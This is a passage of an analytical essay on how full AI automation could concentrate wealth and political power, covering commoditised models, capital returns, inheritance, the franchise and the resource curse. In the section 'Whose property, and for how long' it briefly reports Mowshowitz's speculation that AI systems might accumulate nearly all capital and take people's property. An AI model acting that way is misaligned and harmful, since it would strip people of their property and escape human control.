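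Their stronger argument is that catching up costs far less than leading. Each further improvement takes many times more computing, so a developer that spends a tenth as much can still offer a model nearly as good. They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, although that figure leaves out the research behind it.

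Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a developer can build a lasting lead from its users' data. Developers now improve models largely by setting them hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and a company can write such problems without any customers.

The value of a few months' lead depends on the task. Once a cheap model can translate contracts well enough, a translation agency has little reason to buy a better one. But a drug company racing for a patent, or a trading firm competing with others, might pay almost any price to be slightly ahead. A developer that stayed three months in front could sell to such customers indefinitely, even as rivals caught up with each of its models. Goldstein and Salib's argument is much stronger for tasks like translation, and nobody knows how spending would divide between the two kinds of task in an automated economy.

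Goldstein and Salib also sketch a competitive future. By 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1 per cent. Each makes $100 billion in profit, about as much as today's most successful technology firms, in a world economy of $672 trillion. Most of the gain goes to other people, though Goldstein and Salib accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chip manufacturer, could take it instead.

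Others who expect models to become commodities disagree about who would benefit. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the future market to an electricity grid, with several suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. The essayists Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, expect lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce positions that AI depends on to be useful. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent, and that the people who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. In their view, cheap AI could still produce a small group of very rich owners.

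### Prices and profits in late 2026

The chip supplier NVIDIA is making far more money than OpenAI, one of the leading developers. In the three months to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so products it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to supply. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its revenue had almost tripled in a year, but Fortune reported in December that it had stalled at an annual rate of about $50 billion over the previous two months.

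These figures look most like the table's third row, in which developers compete and chips are scarce. They don't rule out a later monopoly. Goldstein and Salib attribute the developers' losses mainly to spending on research and growth, and investors may be accepting those losses because they expect a few winners to raise prices later. Nvidia's margin may not last either. If machines could design chips and build the factories to make them, the chip shortage might end, or electricity or land might become the scarce input instead.

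Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92 per cent in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, while improving the model. Goldstein and Salib put the price of a million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) at $10 for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that, as a coding agent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. Chip rents can stay high while the price of a task falls, because each hour of computing now gets more done.

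Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge for older abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the lag varies by subject. It would also be longer if the comparison included unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold.

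Early evidence on firms that use AI doesn't show large companies taking all the gains. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds no significant link between adopting older, non-generative AI and gaining market power. Generative AI seems to create opportunities for smaller firms, but also to give an advantage to firms that were already more capable. Sales are more concentrated where AI invention is more concentrated, though the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

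### Young workers and the labour share

If firms were already keeping the gains from AI at their workers' expense, young people might feel it first, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that the Banque de France found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

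In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A general slowdown could explain much of the decline, so a fall in youth hiring in exposed jobs by itself is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The American and French comparisons between more and less exposed jobs are stronger evidence, and they suggest a real but limited effect on people starting out.

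An employer that hires fewer people might keep the wages it saves as profit, spend them on AI or pass them on in lower prices, so a fall in hiring doesn't show who gained. National accounts don't help much yet. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the labour share in American business outside farming has fallen to about 56 per cent, though changes in accounting may explain part of the fall. AI profits are also still small relative to the whole economy. Nvidia's profits, at the latest quarterly rate, are about a quarter of 1 per cent of world output, so even a very unequal division of the gains from AI would barely change labour's share of world income.

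In all three countries, a young person who can't get a job in an occupation exposed to AI can look for one elsewhere. Full automation would remove that alternative. Employers have cut back on junior coders while wages elsewhere held up, but we can't infer much from this about what would happen if machines could do the other jobs too.

### Separate effects on wages and wealth

AI can make wages more equal while making wealth less equal. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) found this using a model of the British economy in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in jobs where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. When AI takes over some of those tasks, high earners lose wages, while low earners gain from the general rise in productivity.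 But high earners own the most wealth and hold more of it in shares and other high-return assets, so they benefit most when returns on capital rise.

| Change in Gini coefficient, in percentage points | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| AI | -1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 | +6.89 |

The wage result is less certain than the wealth result. If AI makes well-paid workers more productive instead of simply replacing them, their wages fall by less, low earners gain less or lose, and wage inequality may not shrink. Wealth inequality still rises markedly. It rises further when Rockall and colleagues let firms decide how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money.

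The model assumes partial automation, in which AI affects about as much work as earlier automation did and jobs that account for 30 per cent of all hours are exposed. If wages fell to almost nothing, their distribution would hardly matter and the wealth result would be the important one. That result may also understate the gains at the very top, because the survey sample used for the model left out entrepreneurs and the self-employed.

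## Whether ownership of capital keeps concentrating

Surveys can show how concentrated capital ownership is today. Whether the largest owners' share would keep growing under full automation depends on how people save, invest and leave money to their children in an economy that does not yet exist.

### Who owns what now

Other estimates of American inequality are higher than Trammell and Patel's Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The Swiss bank UBS now puts the wealth figure at 0.77 and calculates that the average American adult has $696,277 while the median adult has $68,998 (Fortune, 2026). *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States* (Kuhn and Ríos-Rull, 2025) reports 0.83 for wealth and 0.61 for income, based on the Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey, which makes a special effort to reach the rich. Trammell and Patel originally used 0.83 for wealth too,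 from an older UBS report, but dropped it because UBS had taken the report offline and they suspected an error, though the Federal Reserve survey suggests the figure was reasonable.

If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise by 0.33 on Trammell and Patel's figures but by only 0.22 on the survey's, because incomes in the survey are already very unequal.

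U.S. wealth has become more concentrated since 1989, but not steadily. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull report that the Gini for wealth rose from 0.79 in 1989 to 0.86 in 2016, then fell to 0.83 in 2022 because house prices rose and middle-class families own a lot of housing. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that three years of large stock market gains then pushed concentration up again. Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) describes the 32.5 per cent share as the highest in a Federal Reserve series that goes back to 1989. The bottom half of households holds 2.3 per cent. The survey that Kuhn and Ríos-Rull use measures wealth differently, and it put the top 1 per cent's share at 39 per cent in 2016.

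Ownership of shares is even more concentrated. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of household-owned public stock in 2023. The next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90, and differences within the groups push it higher. The distribution has changed little since. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the poorer half's share at 1.1 per cent in early 2026. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10 per cent own 88 per cent of household stocks held outside retirement accounts.

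### Why houses may not share in the gains

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy, because it doesn't help anyone design, build, power or run a robot. The very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but they won't want an ordinary family home outside Kansas City. Most of that home's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people. Land alone can be very cheap, and the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture.

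Suppose one family has a $200,000 home and $20,000 in shares, while another has a $2 million home and $20 million in shares. If shares triple in value and house prices don't change, the first family's wealth rises by 18 per cent and the second's by 182 per cent. The richer family goes from having 100 times as much as the poorer one to having 238 times as much, although both earned the same return on their shares.

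Wealth has also been concentrating within the top 1 per cent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, analysed Federal Reserve data on the top 0.1 per cent of households, who keep more than half of their assets in stocks and mutual funds. Their wealth more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 per cent, who have more of their money in property, grew by 68 per cent. The average household in the top 0.1 per cent now has about $204 million, 7.7 times the average in the rest of the top 1 per cent.

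A house will still provide shelter, and a family that owns one outright needs less income than a family that rents. Land could also become more valuable if robot factories and solar farms start to fill the countryside, but most homeowners have very little of it.

### How equal fortunes come apart

An unequal distribution doesn't have to become more unequal. If nobody earned wages and everyone had the same tax rate, luck, saving habits and investment returns, all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income might then settle at around 0.95. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a similar future in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser. People who were rich when AI took over would stay rich and the poor would stay poor, but the proportional gap between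 them would stop growing.

It grows again if some people save more or earn more on what they save. Without wages, a fortune grows each year at the rate

$$g = sr$$

where $r$ is the return on capital and $s$ is the fraction of that return the owner reinvests. Suppose two people start with $1 million each and reinvest everything, but one earns 20 per cent a year and the other earns 15 per cent. After 50 years they have $9.1 billion and $1.08 billion, and the ratio between them is

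$$\left(\frac{1.20}{1.15}\right)^{50} \approx 8.4$$

If two people start with equal fortunes and one earns 20 per cent a year while the other earns 15, the first has about 8 times as much after 50 years and 70 times as much after 100. The same gap opens if both earn 20 per cent and one of them spends a quarter of it. If the fortunes grow at 20 and 19 per cent, the richer person has only about 1.5 times as much after 50 years. How far wealth concentrates therefore depends heavily on how large these differences are and whether they persist for decades.

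The rich have tended to save a larger fraction of their income than the poor, partly because living costs take up a smaller share of a larger income. If two households each earn 20 per cent on their capital and spend $50,000 a year, the one with $300,000 can reinvest $10,000 and grow its capital by 3 per cent, while the one with $3 million can reinvest $550,000 and grow its capital by 18 per cent. Trammell and Patel doubt that living costs are the main explanation, because millionaires also save more than people with half their income. But their argument doesn't depend on why some people save more than others, since those who keep doing so will eventually be among the richest.

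Large investors also tend to earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. An analyst who costs $200,000 a year and adds one percentage point to returns would gain a $10 billion fund $100 million, but a family with $50,000 only $500. AI could make this kind of analysis nearly free, but if a bigger budget still buys better advice, the biggest investors will keep some of their advantage.

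### Private companies and new fortunes

Many companies grow fastest while they are still private, when most people can't buy their shares, so founders, early employees and private investors get most of the gains. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. They attribute the rise mostly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to inspect a start-up's software, but someone with $1,000 to invest can't. If the start-up published the details so that small investors could judge them, it would also help its rivals.

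Companies eventually sell shares to the public because millions of savers have money to invest. Trammell and Patel argue that if a few people owned nearly everything, fewer companies would bother going public to raise the little that everyone else could invest. Ordinary savers can still get some exposure to private firms through public companies that own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

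Start-ups also let founders with good ideas become richer than people who inherited their money. That has made wealth more unequal within a generation but has helped stop old families from owning everything. If AI systems start and run the new companies, the founder's share goes to whoever owns the AI, and no newcomers displace the large private investors.

Differences in risk-taking could concentrate wealth even if everyone could buy the same investments. Suppose that each year a venture either triples an investor's money or loses all of it, with equal probability. The average return is 50 per cent, but someone who puts in everything each year has less than a one in a thousand chance of having any money left after ten years. Someone who never invests stays where they started. Under the Kelly rule for maximising long-run growth, an investor would put in a quarter of their wealth each year.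 Their wealth would grow by half in good years and shrink by a quarter in bad ones, for typical growth of about 6 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel note that, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

### Inheritance and trusts

Most people today invest part of their wages while they are young and spend the money when they retire. Under full automation, young people would have little or no pay to save from, so their wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it their parents passed on. Parents also give their children an education, connections and useful habits, but those would no longer help the children earn much.

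Long lives would concentrate wealth further. If people live to 120 and keep their money until they die, their children might inherit at 90. Alexander thinks the largest gaps in wealth might eventually be between generations. Someone who had invested part of a government income for a thousand years would be far richer than someone who had just received their first payment.

Reckless heirs have traditionally been one of the main threats to a family fortune, but the next generation could get jobs or start companies to rebuild it. In an automated economy, if heirs spent everything, they and their descendants might never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to put wealth in trusts that pay heirs an income but don't let them spend the capital quickly. An AI trustee may also be easier to commit to such a policy than a human one.

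Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 4 per cent has to shrink, but one that earns 20 per cent can still grow by about 15 per cent. But legislators partly decide how long the dead can control their money. Most Western countries abolished the fee tail, a legal device for keeping an estate in the family, between one and two centuries ago.

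### When inequality settles down

A fortune can grow quickly for decades and then disappear in a war, a bankruptcy or a divorce. Moll and colleagues include this in their model of automation. Each household has the same probability of losing everything in any given year, and a household that loses everything starts again with only its wages. Wealth then becomes very unequal at the top but doesn't keep getting more unequal, because households lose old fortunes as fast as others build new ones. If $p$ is the yearly probability of ruin, the degree of inequality at the top is

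$$\frac{\text{yearly growth of a surviving fortune}}{p} = \alpha_{net}$$

Here $\alpha_{net}$ is capital's share of income after subtracting depreciation, and wealth includes the value of future wages. If surviving fortunes grow by 2 per cent a year and 4 per cent of households lose everything, the degree of inequality is 0.5. Faster growth raises it and more frequent ruin lowers it.

The ratio equals the capital share because households have to build up the capital that firms use. When machines take over more tasks, firms want more capital relative to labour, and households will supply it only if the return rises. A higher return makes surviving fortunes grow faster, so ownership becomes more concentrated. In one version of the model, as much automation as the United States had between 1980 and 2014 permanently raises the return on wealth from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent.

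If every worker earns the same wage, the share of income going to the top fraction $q$ of households is $q^{1-\alpha_{net}}$. For the top 1 per cent, this gives:

| Capital's share of income, after depreciation | Income of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 95% | 79% |

The top row of the table is much too low for the United States, where the top 1 per cent already received 10 per cent of income in 1980. Moll and colleagues get closer to actual inequality by adding risky investments, which let lucky investors get rich quickly. The table is more useful for showing how steeply concentration could rise as wages shrink.

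This effect is stronger than the one Meade described, in which the labour share falls but the rich own the same fraction of capital as before. In 1980 the top 1 per cent of Americans by income received 15.3 per cent of capital income and 8.3 per cent of wages. If those fractions had stayed fixed, a ten-point rise in capital's share of income would have raised their share of all income by only 0.7 points. Moll and colleagues let ownership change as well, and find that the automation of routine jobs accounts for about three quarters of the increase in inequality among top incomes since 1980.

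The evidence on returns is reasonably consistent with their explanation. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' overall wealth rose between 1980 and 2007, and that the gap between this return and an adjusted measure of economic growth widened by 0.7 to 2 percentage points. Interest on government bonds fell over this period, which seems to contradict a theory in which capital earns more, but rich investors mostly own businesses and shares.

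Unequal access to financial markets makes the effect larger. In the fuller version of the model, some households can invest in businesses while the rest can buy only bonds, and automation widens the gap between the two returns. People may also avoid the stock market by choice. Gomes, Jansson and Karabulut (2024), in *Do Robots Increase Wealth Dispersion?*, found that households more exposed to automation at work built up less wealth, partly because they moved savings out of stocks when their jobs became riskier. That is sensible for someone who may need the money soon, but it leaves the people most likely to lose wages to machines with a smaller share of the companies that gain.

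Inequality levels off in this model because a ruined household can go back to work and start saving again. Full automation could remove that option. As capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, so does the income share of the top 1 per cent, and a household that loses everything has almost nothing to start again with. A guaranteed income could replace wages as a means of recovery, provided people could save part of it and invest on good terms. Without something like that, random losses would leave more people with nothing instead of limiting inequality.

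### Poor countries without an advantage in labour

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. A rich country has to invent something new to grow, while a poor one can import machines and methods that already exist and put underused workers to work with them. If sewing costs $3 an hour in one country and $30 in another, a clothing company has a good reason to build its factory in the first. If a robot can sew anywhere for $2 an hour, the company might as well build near its customers or wherever electricity is cheapest.

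Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that catch-up growth could end once capital can easily replace labour. A country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital its people own. A country that starts with a tenth as much capital per person as another would stay at about a tenth of the other's income per person, even if both grew very fast. Foreign companies might still build robot factories in the poorer country, but most of the profits would go abroad.

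Oil, minerals and sunlight could help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their energy, even though the region has few workers. But natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, so the poorest countries would gain no more than that even if they owned every mine and oil well. Foreigners already own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

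That 5 per cent could rise a lot if people eventually built so many factories and solar panels that land and materials ran short. A poor country with plenty of desert might then become rich, provided it still owned the land. Trammell and Patel think this may take a long time. Cheap AI doctors, engineers and teachers could raise living standards in poor countries sooner, but that wouldn't by itself give their people a larger share of the world's capital.

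### Whose property, and for how long

All of this assumes that humans own the capital and that somebody enforces their claims to it. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises but thinks several of the premises are unstated and implausible. For their conclusion to hold, people have to survive, make sensible decisions in a world of much cleverer machines, and remain the main owners of capital. Courts also have to respect private property on any scale, even if one person claims a galaxy.

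Mowshowitz expects AI systems to earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital if the law lets them own property. If it doesn't, AI systems may find it hard to trade and do business. He also thinks they might eventually take people's property while respecting each other's, since groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth that way. He doubts that inheritance will matter much if medicine can stop ageing.

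These are good reasons not to assume that today's rich families will still own most of the capital, but weaker reasons to expect wide ownership. If AI systems or a small group of people seized the capital, ownership would be at least as concentrated as before. If rich people stopped dying, their fortunes could keep growing without estate taxes or disputes among heirs. An elected government might confiscate the largest fortunes and share them out, and Mowshowitz expects something like that if voters stay in control. Whether they do may depend on whether anyone still needs their work.

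### What breaks up fortunes

Large families can also break up a fortune. A tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the fortune grows 4.3-fold in 30 years, so each heir ends up with about as much as the parent started with. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year, they rise by 81 per cent over the same period, leaving each heir less rich relative to ordinary workers than the parent was.

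Dividing estates among children does less to reduce inequality once nobody earns wages. If rich and poor families both have four children, each child gets a quarter of what the parents had, and the relative gap stays the same. The gap narrows only if the rich have more children than everyone else. Alexander suggests that some of them might, using artificial wombs and robot nannies, but that others would keep their fortunes intact, which would keep wealth concentrated.

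Bad luck and competition may do more. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that some companies that were doing well ten years ago are now struggling, while some previously obscure ones have become among the largest in the economy. The Federal Reserve's figures could hide a lot of this movement, because they cover whoever is in the top 0.1 per cent each quarter and don't follow the same households over time. Zwick also suspects that the recent gap within the top 1 per cent comes from particular economic shocks and may not last.

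Turnover like this can happen while wealth stays concentrated. If the richest 100 people own half of everything, replacing them with a different 100 every decade wouldn't reduce the Gini coefficient. But the turnover would make it harder for a particular group to entrench itself, which matters for whether a very unequal economy becomes an oligarchy. Trammell and Patel expect less turnover once machines have replaced entrepreneurs, but company owners would still risk backing the wrong technology.

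### Cheaper access to good investments

Technology can also help small investors to catch up. *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2022) studies an American company that manages investments automatically. When the company cut its minimum for opening an account by 90 per cent, participation by middle-class households rose by 110 per cent, and Reher and Sokolinski estimate that these households gained substantially. There was no effect on poorer households. A lower minimum helps only people who have some savings and nowhere good to put them.

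AI could go further by making private companies less expensive to value, or by combining thousands of small accounts into a fund large enough to invest in them. Governments could also make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel think small investors' returns are unlikely to catch up completely. But in the earlier example, narrowing the difference in returns from five percentage points to one reduces the gap after 50 years from 8.4-fold to 1.5-fold. The objection is strongest against the idea that inequality will grow without limit, since equal returns for everyone would stop the distribution from widening but would not reduce existing inequality.

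### Shares of wealth and standards of living

Mowshowitz also asks why it should matter if one person has a nice apartment and a million dollars while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He says he would gladly accept a thousand times his current wealth and freedom from ageing, even if others got far more. In the worked example, the person who fell behind still turned $1 million into $1.08 billion. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably call that a success.

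But returns of 20 per cent a year for 50 years don't help a person who has nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, according to Trammell and Patel, and about 42 per cent owned no stock in 2022. If their wages fell to nothing, people with no wealth couldn't buy even cheap goods. Mowshowitz agrees that markets alone would let such people starve, and that they would need government transfers or private charity. He thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards if the economy grew as much as Trammell and Patel imagine.

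But someone would have to be able to collect that tax. Mowshowitz doesn't think inequality is bad in itself, but he thinks the best argument against it is that enough wealth soon becomes power. If a few people own almost everything, those who live on the tax depend on the owners being unable or unwilling to stop paying it.

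## Why political power may depend on labour being needed

People who live on a tax need a way to make sure that others keep paying it. Workers have had leverage because an employer or government that treats them badly enough can lose their labour and much of its own income. The third premise of the case for oligarchy is that full automation would end this leverage and leave political power with the owners of the machines. People who defend this premise usually start from a theory of why the rich agreed to share power.

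### Why the rich gave the poor the vote

During the nineteenth century, the small elites that ran most Western countries gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that these elites did so to prevent revolution. The rich could have handed out money and kept power, but the poor had no reason to think the payments would continue once the unrest ended. The vote let the poor set taxes even when there was no unrest.

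Suppose an island produces 1,000 baskets of goods a year. Ten rich people get 55 each and 90 poor people get 5 each. In some years the poor are organised enough to overthrow the rich. A revolt would destroy 40 per cent of production, leaving 600 baskets a year for the 90 rebels, or about 6.7 each. Taxes can take at most 40 per cent of income, because people would hide their earnings from a higher tax. If everyone pays 40 per cent and the island shares the revenue equally among all 100 people, each poor person ends up with 7 baskets.

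Seven baskets a year is better than 6.7, so the poor will accept the tax if they expect it every year. But if the rich stay in power, they will pay it only when a revolt is possible. Suppose a revolt is possible one year in ten, and people value a basket next year at 95 per cent of a basket now. The offer is then worth the same as a steady 5.3 baskets a year, so the poor do better by revolting. The rich can prevent a revolt by giving the poor the vote, because the poor majority will then choose the tax every year.

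If a revolt were possible in more than about 82 per cent of years, the poor would trust a promise of money alone, because the rich could hardly ever stop paying. A well-organised working class can therefore delay democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare programme decades before it became a full democracy in 1919.

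The British record fits this account well. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Another large extension of the vote followed the Hyde Park riots of 1866. Taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. Revolution in a neighbouring country could also be enough to prompt reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the French and German uprisings of 1848.

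### How automation changes the bargain

The choice facing the poor comes down to one comparison. They revolt if

$$p\,\frac{mY}{n} > a$$

Here $Y$ is total income, $m$ is the fraction of production that survives a revolt, $n$ is the number of poor people, and $a$ is what each of them gets by accepting the rich's offer. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. Adding $p$, the chance of success, shows the effect of better policing. For simplicity, rebels get nothing if their revolt fails.

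Automated production gives the poor more reason to revolt. Suppose machines raise the island's income to 10,000 baskets and wages fall to zero. Without transfers, $a$ is zero, while a successful revolt would bring each rebel 67 baskets. If a revolt has an even chance of success, the rich have to offer each poor person 33 baskets a year to keep the peace, more than six times the old wage.

Automated policing makes the poor much less likely to win. If cameras, software and armed drones cut their chance of success to 1 per cent, the rich can keep the peace by giving each poor person two thirds of a basket. The poor would then be far worse off than before, even though the island is ten times as rich. They would need a 7.5 per cent chance of success to bargain for exactly what they used to earn.

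Most revolts have also depended on soldiers who refused to fire. Units of the German army were in revolt when Germany became a democracy. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robot army that obeyed its owners would remove the risk to them of troops refusing orders. Strikes would also lose their force. The rich might even be able to disable captured machines remotely, which would lower $m$ and leave the rebels with less to gain.

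In a later paper, Acemoglu and Robinson consider repression as an alternative to democracy, and begin with Machiavelli's advice that men must be "either crushed or pampered". Automation makes both options cheaper. An owner with 10,000 baskets can easily afford to pamper people, but crushing them may cost even less.

The comparison shows how people without a vote might win one. Citizens of a democracy already have the vote, and the 2000 model assumes that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* drops that assumption, noting that Latin American armies have often seized power to reduce redistribution. On this view, the vote lasts as long as abolishing it would cost the rich more than they would save in taxes. If most people lived on transfers, the rich would save more by abolishing the vote, and robot police might make the attempt less risky.

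### Other explanations for democracy

The argument would be weaker if the rich had shared power for other reasons, but Acemoglu and Robinson reject several alternatives as the main cause. Enlightenment ideas were already widespread in Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they can't easily explain why Sweden and Germany became democracies so much later than France. Britain's Conservatives probably didn't pass the 1867 reform to win the gratitude of new voters, since it more than doubled the electorate in the towns, where the party was weak, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that changing values explain why British women got the vote, since the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution.

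In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on the rise of democracy, von Knebel concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic. That is a weak test, because British governments feared large, angry crowds, most of which had few guns. But von Knebel also finds some support for two other explanations. One is that governments needed millions of willing soldiers, and most European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of a major war. The other is that employers needed educated workers, so the rich had less reason to oppose the public schools that voters wanted.

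These accounts disagree about the past, but they mostly lead to the same worry about full automation. A country with robot soldiers doesn't need conscripts, and a company with AI engineers doesn't need graduates. The exception is the account that credits changing values. If people extended the vote to women because they came to think it was fair, they might also keep it for people whose work has no economic value.

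### From a new source of revenue to neglect

A government can also lose interest in its people without any conflict between rich and poor. Rentier states get most of their income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxes on their people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could put every government in this position.

The argument begins with how a government gets its money. If it taxes wages at 30 per cent, and a $10,000 training course raises a worker's pay by $2,000 a year, the treasury gets back $600 a year and recovers the cost in 17 years. So even a selfish government has a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts. The people who benefit then have more money and education, which helps them demand other things.

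An oil state can raise more revenue by drilling another well. It needs roads to the port and some engineers, but educating everyone else adds little revenue. People who remain poor find it harder to organise, so the government can neglect them unless they threaten its survival. AI would make a government even less dependent on its people, because it could replace the engineers, officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

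Drago and Laine use this argument against the idea that human jobs will survive because customers prefer people. Parents may want human teachers, but somebody has to pay for the school. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies elsewhere came to supply as large a share as oil does in those two countries, governments' incentives would have changed.

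But governments also spend money on people because they vote. A retired person brings in little revenue but still gets a pension and medical care. Drago and Laine agree that democracy may allow a country to escape the curse, so the argument applies most directly to dictatorships. For democracies, it shows only that voters would lose one of their two sources of influence.

### What oil has done to governments

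Researchers have argued for decades about whether oil keeps dictators in power. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the evidence in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust support for the claims that it does and that oil increases some kinds of corruption.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing the two shows little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Causation may also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that conflict and bad institutions make countries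 dependent on resources, perhaps because other industries can't grow there.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil's link to democracy depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil countries. They also dispute Haber and Menaldo's conclusion that resources had done no harm in 45 of 53 resource-dependent countries. Most of the 45 had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had moved towards democracy much faster.

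Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Before then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poor countries' oil. Afterwards the money went to governments, which could use it to cut taxes and reward supporters. This is the most convincing explanation of the conflicting results, and it means that oil strengthened rulers once they received the money themselves. With AI, private companies might gain power at the government's expense if they kept most of the income. Nationalising them would put the government in the same position as the oil states after 1980.

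Countries that are already democratic when they find oil seem to do better than those that aren't. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and can strike, so we can't tell from Norway what would happen if nobody needed their labour.

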